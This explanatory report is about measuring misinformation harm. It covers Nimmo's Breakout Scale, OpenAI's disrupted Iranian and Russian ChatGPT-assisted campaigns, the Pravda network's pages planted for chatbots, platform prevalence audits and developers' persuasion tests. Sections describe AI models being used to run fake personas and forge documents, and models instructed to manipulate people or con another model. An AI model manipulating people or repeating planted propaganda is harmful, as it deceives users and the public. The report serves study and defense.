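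*Estimating the lost benefits of antiretroviral drug use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. It estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The false claim may not have caused all of this harm, because the government also cited the cost of the drugs. But even a tenth of the deaths would be 33,000, and no one could have predicted them from the number of South Africans who had seen the claim.

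Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which false claims reached a large audience but could do little harm. In 2026, false claims about the health benefits of unpasteurized milk spread widely in Hong Kong, and many people believed them. The milk is dangerous, but shops there do not sell it, so believers had almost no way to hurt themselves.

### Nimmo's Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, designed the Breakout Scale, which takes some account of who spreads a claim. It has six categories, modeled on those for tropical storms. He published the scale in 2020 and revised it in an essay for *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

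| Category | What puts an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and in one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| 2 | It is on several platforms but stays in its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums |
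| 3 | Several communities share it on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before major news outlets covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report its claims uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets by Russian trolls |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| 6 | It has a direct effect on events, laws, policy or diplomacy, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by a covert Indian operation |

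A "community" here means like-minded people who get content from the same source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platforms" include newspapers and celebrities as well as social media. So a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can stay in Category 1, because everyone who sees its posts may already agree with them. An operation with far fewer views can reach Category 5 if a politician repeats its claim.

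The Secondary Infektion operation's forgeries usually attracted no engagement from real users. Then, weeks before a British general election, the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented a set of leaked trade documents that the operation had planted online. Nimmo says Corbyn's presentation moved the operation straight from Category 2 to Category 5. Researchers could connect the operation to the leak only because they had studied its earlier failures.

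The categories are ranks, so a Category 4 operation can't be assumed to do twice the harm of a Category 2 one, and adding up the categories of ten operations doesn't give their total harm. Nimmo also says the scale measures potential impact. Investigators use it to decide which operation to examine first and whether to publicize it, since exposing an unnoticed campaign could give it press coverage.

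### The campaigns OpenAI reported in October 2026

Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses his scale to grade the influence campaigns it finds among its users. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one campaign run from Iran and another from Russia.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US-Iran conflict and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower count measures only potential exposure. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which received few views, likes or replies.

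Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The grade for the comments fits the evidence. The grade for the articles depends on which outlets count as mainstream media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that one invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US website. Anyone can publish in that section without staff review, so posting there is closer to posting on social media than to persuading an editor to run an article.

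The articles published by Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, are stronger evidence for Category 4. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors. But most outlets in the campaign were small or medium-sized, whereas Nimmo's examples of Category 4 include a major newspaper and a national press agency.

The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In internal reports, its operators claimed they had posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that at least one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people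 who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

OpenAI graded this campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. That grade is cautious, and there is a reasonable argument for Category 6. Nimmo's essay gives that higher grade when a false story leads a member of a parliament to call for banning an organization. The Polish politician called for a ban on individuals, which is very similar. The operators also seem to have caused a real school event, although Nimmo notes that an event can be a platform for a message rather than its effect. On the other hand, the politician's suggestion did not change any law, and the school event was real even though the instructions behind it were fake.

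The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers examined at least some of the campaign's false claims and that officials publicly denied them. A denial proves that a claim reached officials, but not that the public believed it, and it can introduce the claim to people who had never heard it. On the available evidence, these claims reached at least Category 3 if several communities shared them on several platforms, and a higher category only if news outlets or politicians repeated them uncritically.

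The operators' own reports are poor evidence of success. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that OpenAI found the operators exaggerated their achievements and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Like other contractors, people who run propaganda campaigns have a reason to give their superiors impressive numbers.

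A high category does not mean that AI made a large difference either. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. They also controlled a research center in Latin America whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many containing the employees' original research. The Russians could have sent a fake email to Peruvian schools without AI. The lower-rated Iranian campaign may have benefited more from AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write articles that legitimate outlets would accept, and that this would have been much harder for them a few years earlier.

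Both campaigns went further than most that OpenAI has found. According to The Decoder, none of the operations in the company's first report, in 2024, rose above Category 2. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese campaign against US data centers and found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. Of the 30 covert operations the company has now exposed, those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This pattern is based only on operations that used ChatGPT and were caught.

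### Influence that does not need to spread

The Breakout Scale works best for operations designed to attract attention. A campaign to persuade one minister in private would stay in Category 1 until the minister acted publicly, and could then jump to Category 6. A low category therefore reflects a claim's visible spread to date, and is weak evidence of whether the claim has influenced a few powerful people.

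*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism. It cites an operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a company used Claude to run fake social media personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients. The personas built relationships with users instead of trying to go viral. Anthropic concluded that investigators need new ways to assess such operations alongside the Breakout Scale.

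The paper proposes considering conversations between individuals and AI, how well fake personas integrate into communities, and the information contained in AI models. These measures would detect some operations that view counts miss, but they still track access rather than changes in behavior. For example, a fake persona can be a trusted member of a group for months without changing what anyone in it does.

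### Planted pages in chatbot answers

A web page with almost no readers can still influence people if a chatbot uses it. Developers may include the page in the chatbot's training data, or the chatbot may find it through a web search when answering a question. The user then receives the page's claims without visiting it, so the visitor count does not include them.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in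 about 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in the rest. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable sources had not covered. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the references better than deliberate manipulation of the models does. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts.

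The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard used three kinds for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one from a user who wanted help spreading it. This method is useful for finding out whether a chatbot can be made to repeat propaganda, but it overstates how often ordinary users would receive it. The academic audit used fewer chatbots and a small set of questions, so its 5% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use either. Companies have also replaced the models used in both tests.

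More recent evidence is consistent with the data-void explanation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of six chatbots by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute. All six refused to endorse prominent falsehoods about American elections, even when pressed, although they made some smaller factual errors. Journalists and officials have debunked those falsehoods many times, so the chatbots had plenty of accurate material to use. They might have had none to counter a new lie about an obscure local official.

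Even the lower rate could matter. If people asked chatbots 100,000 questions a month about claims the network promotes, a 5% rate would produce 5,000 false answers and a 33% rate would produce 33,000. Both figures are several times the number of people who visit the English-language site. But the 100,000 is invented, and only the companies that run the chatbots could supply the real number. They would also need to work out which false answers came from planted pages, since a chatbot can pick up the same claim from Russian state media or ordinary social media posts.

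### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also help people who have never made one, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Officials had already indicated to reporters that the video was real and showed maintenance work, but President Trump said it was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

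Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether this works in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. In some of these, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by suggesting that nobody could know what was true or by accusing opponents of an attack. Both responses won the politician more support than staying silent or apologizing, including among people from the other party.

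The false denials worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. That may no longer hold, because Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before realistic AI video became widely available. Someone who has since seen many convincing fakes has a better reason to doubt a genuine recording. Checking with a chatbot may not help, since most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests failed to identify AI-generated images, audio and video, sometimes including images they had made themselves.

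The experiments also found no fall in general trust in the media after a false denial, though other research suggests that fakes themselves can lower it. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to a sample of British adults. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media.

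Warnings about misinformation may also contribute. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research that found people who felt "disinformed" were less likely to follow COVID-19 guidelines. They also cite a US study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) in which alarming messages about disinformation reduced satisfaction with democracy. A news report that an AI fake has been viewed hundreds of millions of times could therefore make people more suspicious of real footage, even if few people who saw the fake believed it.

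View counts cannot measure the liar's dividend because the item that people wrongly reject is real. Suppose 2 million people see a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, and 60% of them would normally believe it. The minister calls it a deepfake, and belief falls to 52%. As a result, 160,000 more people wrongly reject the recording, but a count of views of AI-made content would be zero. Counting views of the minister's denial would not measure the harm accurately either. Some people who saw the denial would not have believed it, and others would have doubted the recording without hearing any denial because they knew that AI could have made it.

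## Misinformation's share of what people see: platform reports and a European audit

Prevalence is the share of all content views that goes to one kind of content, such as misinformation. To estimate it, researchers take a random sample of views, label the content in each, and report the percentage that was false or misleading. A random sample can include fakes that no user or fact-checker has reported, but the labelers still have to recognize them.

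The sample has to represent views, not posts. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts, of which ten are fakes with 10,000 views each and the rest are genuine with 100 views each. Fakes make up 1% of the posts but just over half of the views. Facebook (2019) explained that, under its method, a post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once.

A tiny share of views can still be a large total. If a platform has 100 billion views a month and 0.1% go to misinformation, that is 100 million views. Suppose total views then rise to 150 billion and the share falls to 0.08%. Misinformation now gets 120 million views, 20% more than before, even though its share has fallen by 20%. Readers need both figures, because they would think the platform was improving if they saw only the percentage and getting worse if they saw only the total.

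### What Meta and YouTube count as a violation

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of all content views that go to content that breaks the company's rules. Meta calculates it separately for each type of abuse, such as hate speech or nudity. Meta (2022) reported that bullying and harassment accounted for 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook and 4 or 5 of every 10,000 on Instagram. The measure includes views of posts that Meta removed too late and of posts that it never caught.

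YouTube publishes a single "violative view rate" covering nearly all its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% of views in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. YouTube does not say what share of the violating views were of misinformation.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review by an MIT statistician paid for by Google, describes how YouTube samples views. Software first scores each video for its risk of breaking the rules. YouTube then sorts views into four risk groups, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and samples at random within each group, about 4,000 views a day in total. Because violations are rare, it samples the riskier groups more heavily, then weights the results by each group's share of all views. If the software gives a convincing fake a low score, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased,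 because YouTube also samples the low-risk group.

Mistakes by the people who review the sampled videos bias the estimate. YouTube acknowledges that its 95% confidence interval does not account for the quality of reviewers' decisions. Barnett thought errors were unlikely to be common but did not test this. If reviewers missed half the violations and made no other mistakes, the true rate for late 2024 would be 0.16% to 0.18%, far above the published interval.

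YouTube also leaves out spam and live streams, unless a stream later becomes an ordinary video. For misinformation, though, the most important omission is content that the rules allow. Suppose 9 of every 10,000 views go to videos that break the rules and another 200 go to misleading videos that don't. The published rate would be 0.09%, although at least 2% of views went to misleading content. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination would count only if it broke a rule, however many people it misled.

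A rate based on rules also changes when the rules change. YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised its violative view rate. Relaxing the rules can lower the rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) refers to steps the company announced that January to "allow for more speech." If a platform stops banning a false claim, views of that claim no longer count toward its prevalence figure, even if people see the claim as often as before.

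### The European audit

Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization based in Paris, led an audit of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its fact-checkers and their partners looked for any false or misleading claim that could cause public harm, whether or not it broke the platforms' rules. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) reports on posts from March and April 2025, and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports on a second round in October 2025.

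The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The others were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The October searches found about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

After using a language model to filter out irrelevant posts, the researchers drew about 500 posts per platform and country, giving posts with more views a proportionally higher chance of selection. A fact-checker labeled each post, and a second independently labeled a fifth of them. The two agreed 85% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then calculated prevalence as:

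P = M / (M + C + U)

M is the number of posts labeled as misinformation, C the number labeled credible, and U the number of posts that nobody could verify, such as opinions. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
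| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

These intervals account for sample size and disagreements between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that choice in the first round by recalculating prevalence many times with randomly redrawn sets of keywords. TikTok's interval widened to between 12.6% and 25.5%. TikTok still clearly had more misinformation than Instagram or LinkedIn, but its lead over Facebook was no longer certain.

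Some of the increase on TikTok and YouTube could come from a change in which posts the auditors were able to find. Those are the two platforms whose official research tools they could use in October but not in the spring.

The platform figures also combine very different countries. In October, misinformation made up about 39% of the TikTok sample in France and 17% in Spain. Each country contributed a similar number of posts, although Slovakia has less than a tenth of France's population, so TikTok's 25% is closer to an average of four national samples than to the share of all TikTok views in those countries.

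### From five topics to a whole feed

The audit's 25% figure applies only to TikTok posts about the chosen topics, not to everything people watch there. If those topics hypothetically made up 10% of a user's feed, misinformation about them would make up 2.5% of it. Outsiders have no good way to measure the topics' actual share.

Even within the audit's sample, measured prevalence depends on which posts are counted in the denominator. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that TikTok's first-round prevalence fell from 20.1% to 11.2% when they divided by all labeled posts, including irrelevant ones that the filter had failed to remove.

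This helps explain why the audit's figure for YouTube in October is more than 130 times the company's own rate for late 2024. Both figures could be accurate, because YouTube counts only videos that break its rules and divides by views of videos on every subject, including music and games.

The choice of keywords probably pushed the audit's estimates up. Fact-checkers tested ambiguous and misinformation-related keywords and dropped any that produced no viral misinformation in the first 20 results. Weighting the sample by views cannot correct for this, because posts that no keyword found could not be selected.

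Other choices could have made the estimates too low. The researchers excluded posts that disappeared before a fact-checker could label them, even if many people had already seen them. Their main measure also leaves out "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without stating anything clearly false. Including these raises TikTok's October figure from 25% to 40.5%. The audit also misses misinformation on subjects the researchers did not search for, such as fake investment schemes.

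### AI-made images and videos in the audit

In October, the fact-checkers also recorded whether each misleading post contained AI-made images or video. Such content appeared in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Multiplying these shares by each platform's prevalence of misinformation puts AI-made misinformation at about 6% of TikTok's sample on these topics and 2.3% of YouTube's.

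More than half of the AI-made misinformation on both video platforms concerned health. In one YouTube video, an AI-made "Dr. Isabela Navarro" claimed that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label, and the channel earned money from its videos.

Science Feedback also reports that the AI-made misinformation in its sample had about 34 million views. That figure covers only the sampled posts, so it does not estimate total exposure in the four countries. It is also a poor basis for calculating a share, because the researchers favored posts with many views when they drew the sample, and adding up those views counts popularity twice. The percentage of sampled posts is the better estimate of the share.

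In the audit, 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation had a visible label. The report gives the rate as 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and zero elsewhere, but an overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The platform figures add up to roughly 16.5%, so they are probably shares of all the AI-made items in the audit. If so, more than 14% of the AI-made items on TikTok had a label.

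### What data researchers can get

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by national regulators request internal data to study "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission opened an online portal for these vetted requests in November 2025.

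The auditors requested a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language from each platform, and only LinkedIn provided it. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and by February 2026 it had not replied to an appeal. TikTok and YouTube gave access to research tools that can search by keyword or date but cannot draw a random sample. In January 2026, Science Feedback used the new portal to ask all six platforms how much money individual accounts earned and whether particular posts contributed to that income. None had answered by the time it finished its report.

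A random sample of posts would still leave out much of what analysts need to know about exposure. Researchers could estimate the overall prevalence of misinformation on a platform, using their own definition, if they had a random sample of views from the whole feed. They would also need to know each view's country and duration, and how many views a post had received before the platform removed it.

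Records of what individual users saw matter most for estimating harm. A prevalence of 5% could mean that misinformation makes up 5% of everyone's feed, or that one user in 20 sees nothing else and the rest see none. Exposure to the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 was much closer to the second pattern. Article 40(4) could in principle cover such records, but the auditors' experience suggests that getting them would be slow.

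### Correcting for undetected fakes

AI-made content creates another problem because a fake that nobody recognizes counts as genuine. In the audit, this could cause two errors. If an AI-made doctor repeats a claim that fact-checkers know is false, they will label the post misinformation even if they think the doctor is real. The misinformation total is then correct, but AI's share of it is too low. If an AI-made video shows a plausible event that never happened, they may label it credible, which makes both the total and AI's share too low.

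The first error could be large. If fact-checkers recognized only half of the AI-made items in TikTok's misinformation and never mistook real footage for AI, the true AI-made share would be 48% instead of 24%. Science Feedback did not try to detect AI-written text because it is much harder to recognize by eye.

Researchers can correct a share if they know how often their detector is wrong. A false negative is an AI-made item that the detector misses, and a false positive is a genuine item that it flags. If p is the true share of AI-made items, m is the false-negative rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share that the detector flags is:

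q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Rearranging this gives the true share:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 image views are of AI-made images, a true share of 10%. The detector recognizes 39% of them, as the specialized detector RINE did with images posted on X in late 2025, and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 390 AI-made images and 90 genuine ones, so the uncorrected share is 4.8%. The formula gives the true share, (0.048 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.61 − 0.01) = 0.10.

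A detector that gets worse over time can also create a false trend. If the true share of AI-made images was 10%, RINE's 75% detection rate for images from early 2023 and the same 1% false positive rate would have given an uncorrected share of 8.4%. A researcher who used RINE throughout would conclude that AI-made images had become much less common, even if their true share had stayed the same.

Meta's figures could soon have a similar problem. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this. Unless Meta publishes the new system's error rates, readers will not be able to tell whether a change in the figures comes from a change in what people see or a change in how well Meta detects it.

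When AI-made content is rare, false positives matter more. If only 10 of the 10,000 views are of AI-made images, the detector finds about 4 of them and wrongly flags about 100 genuine images. The uncorrected share is about 1.04%, about ten times the true 0.1%. The correction still works if the analyst uses the true false-positive rate of 1%. But an analyst using 0.9% would get a share of about 0.36%, and one using 1.1% would get an impossible negative share. For rare content, the formula is useful only with a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate.

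Human labels need correcting too. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured how often a second review changed the first fact-checker's label, then applied those rates to posts that only one person had labeled. This raised the first-round estimate for YouTube from 6.8% to 8.3% and lowered the one for Facebook in Spain from 3.5% to 1.5%. Science Feedback had already made a similar adjustment to its published figures.

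But this method misses errors that both fact-checkers make. If a fake fools both of them, the calculation treats their shared label as correct. Researchers could measure how often this happens by hiding items they know are AI-made among the posts they give to fact-checkers. They would have to use fakes like those people actually see, and repeat the test as image and video generators improve.

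## How AI risk assessments measure misinformation harm now

AI developers usually assess a model's risks before they release it, when there are no views to count. Most developers that assess misinformation or manipulation test how persuasive the model is. These tests avoid the errors of exposure counts but don't measure how many people the model's output will reach.

### OpenAI's persuasion ratings

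OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defined four levels of persuasion risk. A model rated Low could be as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated Medium could be as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. A model rated High would be as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and one rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

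The document also outlined tests of real effects, in which researchers would compare AI-made and human-made content by how far it changed people's beliefs, how much they donated to charity and whether they installed a browser extension.

OpenAI later rated its o1 model as Medium using a different kind of evidence. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a safety report on a research tool from early 2025, describes a test of this kind. OpenAI took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of replies to these posts by AI models and Reddit users on a scale from 1 to 5.

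OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated the chance that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one. That chance was about 80% to 90% for the models it compared. The human replies came from Reddit users who had changed someone's mind, but OpenAI did not ask the original posters whether the AI replies changed theirs.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues object that this method confuses perceived with actual persuasiveness. They cite research showing that the two rarely correlate, so the rating could be far too high or far too low. Anthropic avoided this problem in a 2024 test by asking people how much they supported a claim before and after they read an argument. But the *Framework* paper found the test's design unclear and noted that duplicates were more common among participants who read human-written arguments.

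OpenAI's percentage also measures how often AI replies outscore human replies, but not by how much. If every human reply scored 3 and every AI reply scored 4, the AI would outscore humans every time, even if no reply changed anyone's mind.

Another test did measure an action, but one taken by an AI model rather than a person. A model playing a con artist tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been told it had just received $100. When deep research played the con artist, it obtained a payment in 36% of the conversations.

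OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits in the system card. It wrote that real risk also depends on how people personalize and distribute content, and that real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance. It also argued that deep research was too slow and costly for mass persuasion, but it did not estimate how many people a campaign could reach.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed it to release a model.

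### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. The new version covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to cause with tools that predate advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed.

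South Africa's delay in supplying HIV drugs shows the effect of these criteria. The estimated death toll of more than 330,000 would easily qualify as severe harm. But the false claim behind the delay spread without AI, and the deaths built up over years in which the government could have changed course. A similar case involving AI might therefore fail two of the five criteria.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argues that OpenAI should at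 least have kept it as a research category. Research categories cover possible severe risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, which seems a fair description of persuasion.

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical level for cybersecurity in September.

OpenAI covers manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three and divides them into tiers, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing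 before it.

A good argument for monitoring is that nobody can observe a campaign's audience before the campaign exists. OpenAI's investigations of the Russian and Iranian campaigns revealed which outlets and politicians picked up the campaigns' material, which no laboratory test could have shown. But OpenAI can find only operations that use its products, and only some of those.

The document's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The nearly $900 million in AI-related fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came from more than 22,000 complaints, so even if the total doubled, no single fraud would necessarily come close to the threshold. OpenAI does not limit systemic risk to such incidents, but a per-incident threshold is a poor way to detect harm spread over many victims.

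### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the level applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and says it concerns direct interactions between people and AI. A fake video in someone's feed would therefore fall outside it.

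Google's tests measure effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with the model or read information cards. They then rated the belief again and decided whether to make two commitments, one of which involved real money.

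The cards also favored one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written information. That is closer to a marginal effect than what a comparison with no information would measure. However, participants had to have the conversation, so the tests still guarantee exposure.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In some conversations they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in others they told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

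Some tests score only attempts to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), for example, an AI evaluator rates how far a message is an attempt to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Such a score can show whether a model agrees to argue for something harmful, but not how much harm would follow. Akbulut and colleagues found different results across subjects and countries, so a test in Britain may not predict effects in India.

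Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do when one of its own reaches the manipulation level. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its release adds little risk. The comparison is with other AI models, not with human persuasion. If five companies each release a model because the other four models are just as dangerous, each company can be right that its own model adds little harm, even though the five together do a great deal.

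### An AI model in place of a voter

The most questionable of these methods uses one AI model to persuade another. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests on 8,913 people and parallel tests in which OpenAI's o4-mini played the voter. Each voter rated their agreement with a statement, such as one in favor of nuclear energy, from 1 to 10. A persuader model then argued against the voter's initial view, and the voter gave a second rating. The success rate is:

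S = Nₐ / N

N is the number of conversations, and Nₐ is the number in which the voter's opinion moved in the intended direction. A rate above 60% crosses the laboratory's "yellow line", an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards.

With human voters, success rates ranged from 41% to 63%, and only one of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, crossed the line into the yellow zone. When o4-mini acted as the voter on the same topics, eight of ten models crossed it. The report's conclusion that most models belong in the yellow zone therefore depends on simulated voters.

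The average success rate was 76% with simulated voters and 51% with people. Shanghai AI Lab warns that models cannot directly replace people in risk assessments, but suggests that researchers might correct for the difference because the two sets of results follow similar trends. This is doubtful because no single correction would fit both GPT-4o, which succeeded with 89.5% of simulated voters and 43.5% of people, and o4-mini, which succeeded with about 55% and 54%.

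The human results also have a weakness, because the report describes no control group. People often give a slightly different rating when asked twice. A person who starts at 1 cannot go lower, so any random change counts as successful persuasion. About 15% of people moved in the wrong direction after talking to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 28% did after talking to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the least persuasive model. If all these changes were random, and random changes were equally common in both directions, subtracting them would lower the success rates from 63% to 48% for Claude and from 41% to 13% for Qwen.

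### What public bodies ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers efforts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That includes both mass campaigns and a false claim aimed at one president. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm but can choose their own tests.

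Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so pre-release tests have to use a substitute, such as a small financial decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews other people's research and does not rate individual models. Real-world evidence is still limited, so the report provides little basis for estimating total harm.

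The table compares what each assessment includes. None of them estimates how many people would receive the content.

| Assessment | People reached | Attention | Change in belief | Action | Severity | Comparison with non-AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ratings up to early 2025 | No | No | No, perceived persuasiveness | Only by AI models | In the definitions of levels | Yes, human replies |
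| OpenAI's governance framework | No | No | No | No | No estimate for manipulation | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues' tests for Google DeepMind | No | Conversation required | Yes | Yes, including a commitment of money | No | Yes, information cards |
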